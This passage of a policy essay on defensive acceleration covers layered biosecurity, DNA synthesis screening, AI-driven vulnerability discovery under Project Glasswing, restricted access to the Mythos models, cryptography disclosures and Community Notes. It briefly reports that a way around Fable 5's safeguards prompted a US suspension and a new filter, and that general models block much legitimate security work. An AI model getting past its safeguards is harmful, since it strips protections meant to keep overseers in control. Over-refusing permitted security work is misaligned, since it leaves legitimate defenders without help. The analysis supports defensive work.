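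The software model shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find x of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is x × (10 − x)/10. That number is 0.9 when each finds one flaw, rises to 2.5 when each finds five, falls to 1.6 at eight, and reaches zero when both find all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern, though it can also occur without them:

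- Full protection of any one point makes an attack there almost certain to fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with too little protection.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some point.

Missile defence probably fails the test, because interceptors packed into a solid wall around a ship would get in one another's way. If each interceptor hits its missile 90% of the time, then on average one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. More investment on both sides therefore leaves the ship worse off.

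They leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions are useful here. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, and there is no fixed list of pathogens, so a defender who relies on vaccines alone may never cover everything. Clean air and masks are more like the wall, because the number of buildings and people is finite and a filter catches particles without anyone having to identify the virus in them. Defence against disease is also easier in one respect than the conditions imply, because it only has to prevent enough infections for the outbreak to die out.

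Many people who work on AI risk are less hopeful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology, because a pathogen multiplies before anyone can deploy countermeasures and many viruses still have no cure. It recommends spreading dual-use technology widely only if the technology favours defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The point about multiplication is strong against defences that people start making after an outbreak begins, but much weaker against defences already in place.

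In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts predictions that a new technology will tip the balance, partly because death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This objection seems right, because deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. A history of wars between states is also weak evidence about what a small group could do with a new pathogen.

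### How several weak layers can stop an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose that R starts at 3, that air cleaning halves it and that masks cut what remains by 40%:

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

The table shows what happens to an outbreak that begins with 100 cases, ignoring the immunity that people gain by recovering.

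| Protection | R | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Masks only | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Air cleaning only | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Both | 0.9 | 35 |

Neither measure would stop this outbreak alone. With both, about 1,000 people would catch the disease in total, including the first 100.

The calculation assumes that air cleaning works everywhere people infect one another. If it instead halves transmission only in public buildings, and 60% of infections happen there, it cuts R by 30% rather than 50%. R with masks is then 1.26, so the outbreak keeps growing. Results near the threshold are very sensitive to such details.

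Buterin tells a story set in 2042 that relies on this kind of multiplication. A virus that could have been five times worse than Covid-19 disappears within two months. Air filters have already reduced its spread, and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. The story is fiction, and its outcome depends mostly on the pocket tester. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), which answers a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, gives a more sober list: filtration, ventilation and ultraviolet light, passive testing, and ways of boosting the immune system that people could manufacture locally. The evidence is much stronger for some of these measures than for others.

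### Early detection

If infections double every four days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier is about an eleventh of the size. Wastewater is a good place to look because infected people shed many viruses into it whether or not they see a doctor.

In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage before any doctor had reported a paralysed patient. The health service offered a vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, and London had no confirmed case of paralysis. They were looking for a known virus, though. Most wastewater programmes use PCR, which copies genetic sequences chosen in advance and so cannot find a virus that nobody has described. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect new viruses. It costs more, because human viruses make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage.

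The United States built a national wastewater monitoring system during the Covid-19 pandemic, with more than a thousand sampling sites. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting the system's budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

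People can use detection to decide when to put on masks, stay at home and start work on a vaccine. Detection lowers R only through these responses, so it is worth little where nobody is ready to act.

### Clean indoor air

Buildings can remove airborne pathogens by bringing in outside air, filtering indoor air or disinfecting it with ultraviolet light. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at wavelengths that kill microbes but barely penetrate human skin and eyes, so the lamps can run while people are in the room.

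In a 2022 laboratory study, Ewan Eadie and colleagues installed five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber, and airborne bacteria fell by 98%. Ventilation would have needed to replace the air about 184 times an hour to achieve the same reduction, compared with a few times an hour in an ordinary office.

Results from buildings in use are more mixed. William Wells and colleagues put older ultraviolet lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia, and during a measles epidemic in 1941 about 13% of the susceptible children there fell ill, against 54% in classrooms without lamps. Later school trials did not reproduce this result, possibly because the children infected one another on buses and at home. In the Italian region of Marche, Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms during the Covid-19 pandemic and found at least 74% less infection in those with mechanical ventilation.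 But the study was not randomised, and schools with ventilation may have differed in other ways. In 2025, a randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in South Australian care homes reported about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance.

Coverage is the obvious explanation for the gap between the chamber and care home results, since a lamp in the dining room does not prevent infections in a bedroom. If so, halving R as in the example above is possible in principle, but it would require clean air in most of the places where people spend time together, and nobody has tried that across a whole city.

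Adoption is largely up to building owners. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society whose standards many building codes follow, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols. It specifies how much clean air each person in a room should get during an outbreak, but it is binding only where a government or a contract requires it.

### Masks and respirators

The largest mask trial took place in 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 340,000 adults. In half the villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and the share of people who had both Covid symptoms and antibodies fell by about 9%. The result was clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. A smaller Danish trial in 2020 tested only whether masks protect the wearer. In that trial, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the control group were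 infected, a difference too small to settle the question.

The Bangladeshi figure is far below the 40% in the example, but only about three in ten villagers changed their behaviour. If the effect grew in proportion, universal use would cut infections by about 30%. R in the example would then be 1.05, so the outbreak would still grow slowly, but a third measure that cut transmission by 10% would reverse it. Well-fitting respirators filter much better than surgical masks, and people can use some kinds for months, so a household or hospital can buy them long before it needs them.

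Few did so before Covid-19. When the pandemic began, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

### Fast vaccines

Vaccines have the best trial results of any layer. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group caught Covid-19 and eight in the vaccine group did, an efficacy of 95%. Their weakness is delay. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the first volunteers received an experimental vaccine in March, but regulators first approved a fully tested one in December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of that time, rather than invention.

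The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An uncontrolled outbreak could still spread faster. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 days is 20 rounds. At R = 3, a single case could in theory lead to 3.5 billion new cases in the twentieth round, so the disease would already have spread through the population, whereas at R = 1.1 it would lead to about seven. Masks and clean air are therefore valuable even if they don't push R below 1, because they can keep the outbreak small until the vaccine is ready.

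American policy has moved the other way. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest in 2020. The projects belonged to BARDA, the agency that pays for medical defences against pandemics and attacks. According to *Reasons to be pessimistic (and optimistic) on the future of biosecurity*, the government's budget proposal for 2026 would also have cut BARDA's funding by $361 million. Red Queen Bio, a new company, raised $15 million to design treatments against bioterrorism, but according to the same essay it is hard to see who such companies' customers will be if not agencies like BARDA.

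### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis screening is meant to prevent an outbreak, whereas the layers described so far limit one that has already begun. Companies make DNA to order for researchers, and screening means checking whether an order contains a sequence linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In the many-actors model, screening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and reports of suspicious orders may help the police stop an attempt early.

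Until recently, screening depended mostly on companies' goodwill. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there was no agreed way to verify that a company was screening effectively. Companies that screened properly bore the cost and risked losing customers to faster, less careful rivals.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards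 and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also run realistic tests on suppliers, whereas the earlier framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Benchtop machines must not run any job that the software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not reach privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's role depends on the agency's budget. NTI therefore wants Congress to extend the requirements to every supplier. A bipartisan bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening compulsory for all companies that sell to American customers and would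 include audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

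Rules in other countries vary. Under Britain's voluntary guidance, published in October 2024 for all suppliers and users, suppliers verify every customer's identity and ask for updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The European Commission has complained of "divergent or absent" national rules. Its proposed Biotech Act would impose screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the Act as a proposal in April. Some countries have no rules. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it.

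American rules could still have some effect abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* estimates that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants their business has a reason to comply.

There is little public evidence on how much screening reduces the risk, and its supporters still describe the main results as targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio accepts that advances in AI and biotechnology could make screening less robust than it had hoped, in which case it would put its effort elsewhere. It makes sense to treat screening as one layer of defence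 that may weaken, and to develop the other layers without waiting for it.

### Which layers need a central authority

Most of these defences work without anyone in overall charge, but each has some part that individuals and companies are unlikely to provide on their own.

| Layer | What people can do independently | What needs government or a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | A city, airport or university can test its own wastewater | Steady funding, and an agreement to share results quickly |
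| Clean air | Owners can install filters and lamps | Building codes, where owners will not pay for other people's health |
| Masks | Households and employers can store respirators | Large stockpiles, and factories that can expand production |
| Vaccines | Many laboratories can design and test candidates | Approval, and orders placed before anyone knows what will sell |
| DNA screening | Suppliers can screen voluntarily | A rule for suppliers that would otherwise refuse |

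Clean air and masks come closest to what Buterin wants from d/acc. A school that installs filters protects its pupils without needing anyone's permission or knowing who made the virus or why. But much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building, so schools and offices will tend to buy less protection than would be best for everyone. A subsidy can help without giving the government any new power over what people do.

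DNA screening is different, because a careless supplier endangers everyone and has a commercial reason to be careless. Voluntary screening misses those suppliers. A mandate gives the state power, including records of who ordered what and a list of sequences that people cannot buy freely. But this power covers one kind of product, and private companies do most of the checking, so it is far more limited than the universal surveillance Bostrom imagined for a vulnerable world. A mandate is also compatible with many independent AI developers, since it restricts a physical material rather than AI models.

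Central funding can also cause separate defences to weaken at the same time. In 2025 one US administration proposed deep cuts to wastewater monitoring and BARDA, and wound down mRNA projects. Early detection and vaccines both depended on the same federal budget, even though a risk calculation might treat them as separate layers. Filters and respirators that millions of people already own are less exposed to budget cuts, but nobody can buy a vaccine in advance for a disease that does not exist yet.

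## Computer security: giving defenders the lead

The owner of a program can search it for flaws at any time and repair them before an attack, whereas a vaccine for a new disease comes after the disease appears. AI now does much of that searching. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so computer security has become the first large test of whether people can use AI for defence before others use it for attack.

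### How people protect software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner does not want. Developers find flaws by reading code, by running programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs, and increasingly by having an AI model inspect the code. An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw. A developer who learns of a flaw writes a patch, a corrected version of the code, which users then have to install. A hospital may wait months to install a patch because it has to check that the patch doesn't break its equipment. Some devices never receive patches, and their makers often bear little of the cost of a break-in.

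Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaws, whereas patching removes them one at a time. Developers write an exact description of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code had about 8,700 lines, but the proof had about 200,000 and took roughly 20 person-years. Many programs have millions of lines, and almost nobody verifies them because it would take so much work.

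AI may make it cheaper to prove that software is correct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Proofs about software use similar tools. Deciding what the program should do is harder to automate, and proving that code matches the wrong description doesn't make it secure. The proofs also depend on the hardware working as its makers describe, but in 2018 researchers revealed flaws in most modern processors that could let one program read another's secret data.

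Sandboxing limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found. The operating system runs a program in a closed compartment, with access only to the files and connections it needs. The software that enforces these limits can have flaws too, but it is small, which makes it a good candidate for formal verification. Engineers in a US military research programme combined the two methods in an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who were given access to one part of its computer system could not get from there to the flight controls.

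Secure hardware has protections built into the chip. A chip can block software that lacks an approved digital signature from starting, or store secret keys where ordinary programs cannot read them. These protections are hard to bypass remotely, but a flaw in the chip may last until somebody replaces the chip. Whoever controls the list of approved signatures decides what software the owner can run, so this defence can concentrate power.

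### Discovery and patching as a race

Even if defenders find a flaw first, attackers can exploit it before the patch reaches users, as a simple model shows. The model starts with one flaw that neither side knows about. Attackers find it at rate a and defenders at rate d, where a rate of 1 per year means an average wait of one year. Once defenders find the flaw, the patch takes time L to reach users.

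Defenders find the flaw first with probability d/(a + d). Attackers must then keep missing it until the patch arrives, which has probability exp(−aL). Users are safe only if both things happen, so:

chance that attackers can use the flaw = 1 − (d/(a + d)) × exp(−aL)

With made-up rates of a = 1 per year for attackers and d = 3 per year for defenders, defenders find the flaw first three times out of four. Attackers can still use it 42% of the time if the patch takes three months, and 26% of the time if it takes a week. The table shows what happens when AI makes either side, or both, ten times as fast at finding flaws.

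| | a | d | Risk with a three-month delay | Risk with a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | 42% | 26% |
| Faster defenders | 1 | 30 | 25% | 5% |
| Faster attackers | 10 | 3 | 98% | 81% |
| Both faster | 10 | 30 | 94% | 38% |

Making defenders ten times faster at finding flaws, while patches still take three months, reduces the risk about as much as delivering patches within a week without speeding up discovery. Even if defenders found every flaw instantly, a three-month patch delay would leave the risk at 22%. If attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, patches also have to arrive ten times faster, in about nine days, to keep the risk at 42%.

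A head start for defenders can make up for slow patches. Suppose both sides work at the faster rates, but attackers cannot find the flaw until some time after defenders get the new tools. With a three-month patch delay, a two-month head start lowers the risk from 94% to 67%. A three-month head start lowers it to 25%, and a four-month head start to 2%. A head start helps far more once it is longer than the patch delay.

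The model understates the risk of installing a patch late. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who delays faces a higher rate a than the formula assumes.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the frontier lab Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start. It had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to about 50 organisations whose software many others rely on, including Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

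Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code in these projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The table gives Anthropic's figures for high- and critical-severity flaws.

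| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model identified were real, but maintainers had patched only one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Part of the gap exists because software companies usually allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period remained. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

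The rest is the bottleneck described in the race model. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, already swamped with poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code with one of Anthropic's publicly available models made far more patches, about 2,100 in three weeks. Funding maintainers would therefore probably improve open-source security more than building a better tool for finding flaws. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for this purpose in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

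These are mostly a company's figures about its own product. Epoch AI, an outside research group, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure skill at writing exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

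The reviewers were less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase could reflect more searching rather than better searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

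The curl result is encouraging for defenders if it means that thorough searching eventually finds all the flaws in a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software predicts that defenders have the advantage at that point. But curl is only one program, and an unusually well-tested one, and a stronger AI model might still find more flaws in it.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, a model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's but with safeguards that passed some risky requests on security and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic gave approved users a less restricted version, Mythos 5.

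The split was still in place in November 2026. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for security or biomedical research. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic's general models block most security work, so defenders without approval lose legitimate help too.

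There is a good case for calling this defence-first. When Cloudflare or a volunteer maintainer fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the patch benefits, including people who will never have access to Mythos. The group of approved defenders has also grown quickly.

But the labs now decide who belongs to that group. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations seeking access to Mythos Preview, and a similar scheme at OpenAI. A security company that gets in early may build products its competitors cannot match, and the lab also earns money from it. The labs also collect knowledge that would give attackers targets if it were stolen. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could fix them.

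A single government can also take these tools away from defenders worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. It understood that the order was prompted by a way around Fable's safeguards, but said this had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Defenders were without both models for nearly three weeks. Access was back by 1 July, with a new filter that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos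 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Restricting access may not work for long. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A few months' lead can still prevent a lot of harm if people use it to deliver patches, so Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models has made the question of restricting access irrelevant. But that progress is a good reason not to rely on restricted access for lasting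 protection.

Early access is best judged by how long it lasts and who gets the resulting patches. A short lead that produces patches for everyone fits d/acc well. If every new generation of models goes first to the same approved organisations, everyone else stays permanently behind, and the labs become gatekeepers for the world's security. Labs would reduce that danger, without having to give Mythos to everyone, by publishing their criteria, allowing appeals, and reserving places for small maintainers and for public services in poorer countries.

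### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Some weaknesses are in the mathematics a program relies on, so correcting its code does not fix them. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely and sign messages, relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. If somebody finds an easier way to reverse one of these calculations, every system that uses it needs a different algorithm. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand quantum computers, and AI is now another reason to move quickly.

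On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also gave the operators a list of widely used methods to remove, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move.

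Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither company will publish its methods, and both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). A British official whose agency the NSA had briefed confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

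The announcement was easy to confuse with results that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shown these results to outside cryptographers, who form the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the results, including a new quantum attack that would gain on older attacks if engineers scaled the standards up in a particular way. Against the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than attacks that were already far from practical. CIRG expects others to improve the new attack, but still recommends moving to post-quantum encryption, at the highest security level each application can support.

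NIST (2026) reached a similar view on 3 December. It remained confident in its standards after assessing the lattice results and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change, starting with their most critical systems.

The change will still take years. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Otto (2026) reports instead, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, that the order brought the overall deadline forward to 2030. From January 2027, newly purchased national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

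### Secrecy against open defence

Neither the labs nor the agencies have said which algorithms are weak, how weak they are, or how the models found the weaknesses. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the public has only scattered hints to work from. He understands that the outside experts who know more have promised to keep quiet. NIST's only statement names no algorithm, so the most useful technical guidance has come from the NSA, an agency that many cryptographers distrust.

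The race model supports secrecy. Defenders have already found these weaknesses, so the remaining risk is that attackers find them before systems have switched. The probability of this is 1 − exp(−*aL*), where *a* is the rate at which attackers find the weaknesses and *L* is the time until a system switches. If *a* is 0.2 per year, the risk is about 10% for a system that switches by mid-2027, 55% for one that switches at the end of 2030 and 83% for one that waits until the end of 2035. Publishing the method now would increase *a* enormously while most systems are still exposed.

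The same numbers show that secrecy gives defenders only limited time. Two labs made the discovery independently within months of each other, and both warn that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. Switching also does not protect messages that adversaries have already copied and stored, and the NSA says they are doing this.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for defenders. An organisation with a small budget cannot tell whether to replace its website encryption or its software signatures first. Outside experts cannot check whether the new algorithms have the same weakness. The few people who know the method might be able to use it. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, so it has a reason to want other countries' systems to stay weak. There is no public evidence that it has used these discoveries, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

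Cryptographers have long preferred open designs because they trust an algorithm more after many independent experts have tried and failed to break it. CIRG wants AI labs to contribute by sharing what they attacked, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent. Reports of failed attacks are especially useful, since defenders can use them to decide what to adopt and attackers gain little from them. CIRG also recommends combining algorithms that rely on different mathematics and building systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. Secure cryptography also matters for AI governance, because schemes that divide control among several keyholders rely on digital signatures.

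A reasonable compromise would be to name the affected algorithms soon, keep the method secret for longer, and let independent cryptographers from several countries examine it in confidence. Naming an algorithm would help attackers by showing them where to search, but millions of defenders would also know what to replace first. The method needs a publication date as well. The 90-day convention for software flaws stops a company from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely, but neither the labs nor the government has announced an equivalent for cryptography.

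## Information defence and tools for deciding together

Buterin treats "info defense" as a separate branch of d/acc. Public debate is harder to defend than a hospital's computers, because the hospital can usually tell when somebody has broken in, while people who disagree about an issue also disagree about which claims are lies. If a government or company appointed an official judge of the truth, that judge would have great power over everyone else, and its mistakes would be hard to correct.

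Dividing power makes good collective judgement more important. Keyholders who can pause AI training only by acting together have to agree that there is a danger. Voters have to decide whether to believe a warning about a new model. If AI becomes good enough at persuasion, someone could use it to persuade the people in the divided institutions while leaving the institutions in place. Several tools are designed to help large groups find out what is true, or what they agree on, without a central judge.

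### How Community Notes works

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add corrections to misleading posts. Contributors write notes, and other contributors rate them. In the pilot, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, a note was published only if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group with one political view could get any note published.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating with a sum:

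predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful.
- i(rater) is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- f(rater) and f(note) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the viewpoints match and negative if they clash.
- i(note) is the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint do not explain. This is the note's score.

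The software infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any labels for left or right. It does this by finding the values that best predict the ratings, while penalising large values five times as heavily for μ and the two i terms as for the viewpoints. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high score only if people who usually disagree with each other found it helpful.

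In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its score was at least 0.40. The software then removed about half of the raters and calculated the scores again. It removed those whose early ratings had often differed from the provisional results and those who had written too many poor notes.

For example, suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and they belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

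| | Helpful ratings from camp +1 | Helpful ratings from camp −1 | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note's score | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Shown | Not shown |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the prediction has to be 1 for one camp and 0 for the other. So 0.3 + i + f = 1 and 0.3 + i − f = 0, which gives i = 0.2 and f = 0.5. Both camps like note B equally, so f = 0 and i = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. (The example ignores the penalty, which would pull these values towards zero.)

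In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. In a later, larger survey, the figure for the new method was 26%. Users whom Twitter randomly chose to see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post.

Claims that opponents agree on seem to be true fairly often, though agreement doesn't guarantee truth. One study of notes about Covid-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate.

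### Delays and missing notes

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with a proposed note. They compared each of the 6,757 posts that received a note with a combination of posts that did not, chosen to match its earlier spread. Once a note appeared, further reposts fell by 46.1% and further views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. The two figures for reposts imply that about three-quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

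*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and estimated a larger reduction of 62%. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), another analysis by the same researchers found no effect on engagement with misinformation. These findings can both be true if notes work well where they appear but appear too late and too rarely to change total engagement much.

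*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours before a note appears, whereas a post gets half of its reposts in about 6.25 hours on average. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one shown. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that, among posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked, only 20.5% of those on X had a note, and 3.0% of those on Instagram, which runs a newer version of the system. The system does worse in small languages. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no note that raters found helpful, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

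The requirement for agreement also blocks accurate notes on the most divisive subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, which began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website during a routine update. People and AI systems proposed corrections, but none won the required agreement. Simulations in Mohammadi and colleagues' review suggest that even a small share of biased raters can keep good notes from appearing. Community Notes therefore works least well during bitter elections, when a society may most need accurate corrections.

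False claims recur, so people can save time by reusing notes. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a rival network to X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them. For 48% of the matching Bluesky posts, a helpful note already existed when the post appeared. Anyone can build a service that reuses notes because X publishes them and their ratings.

### AI-written notes

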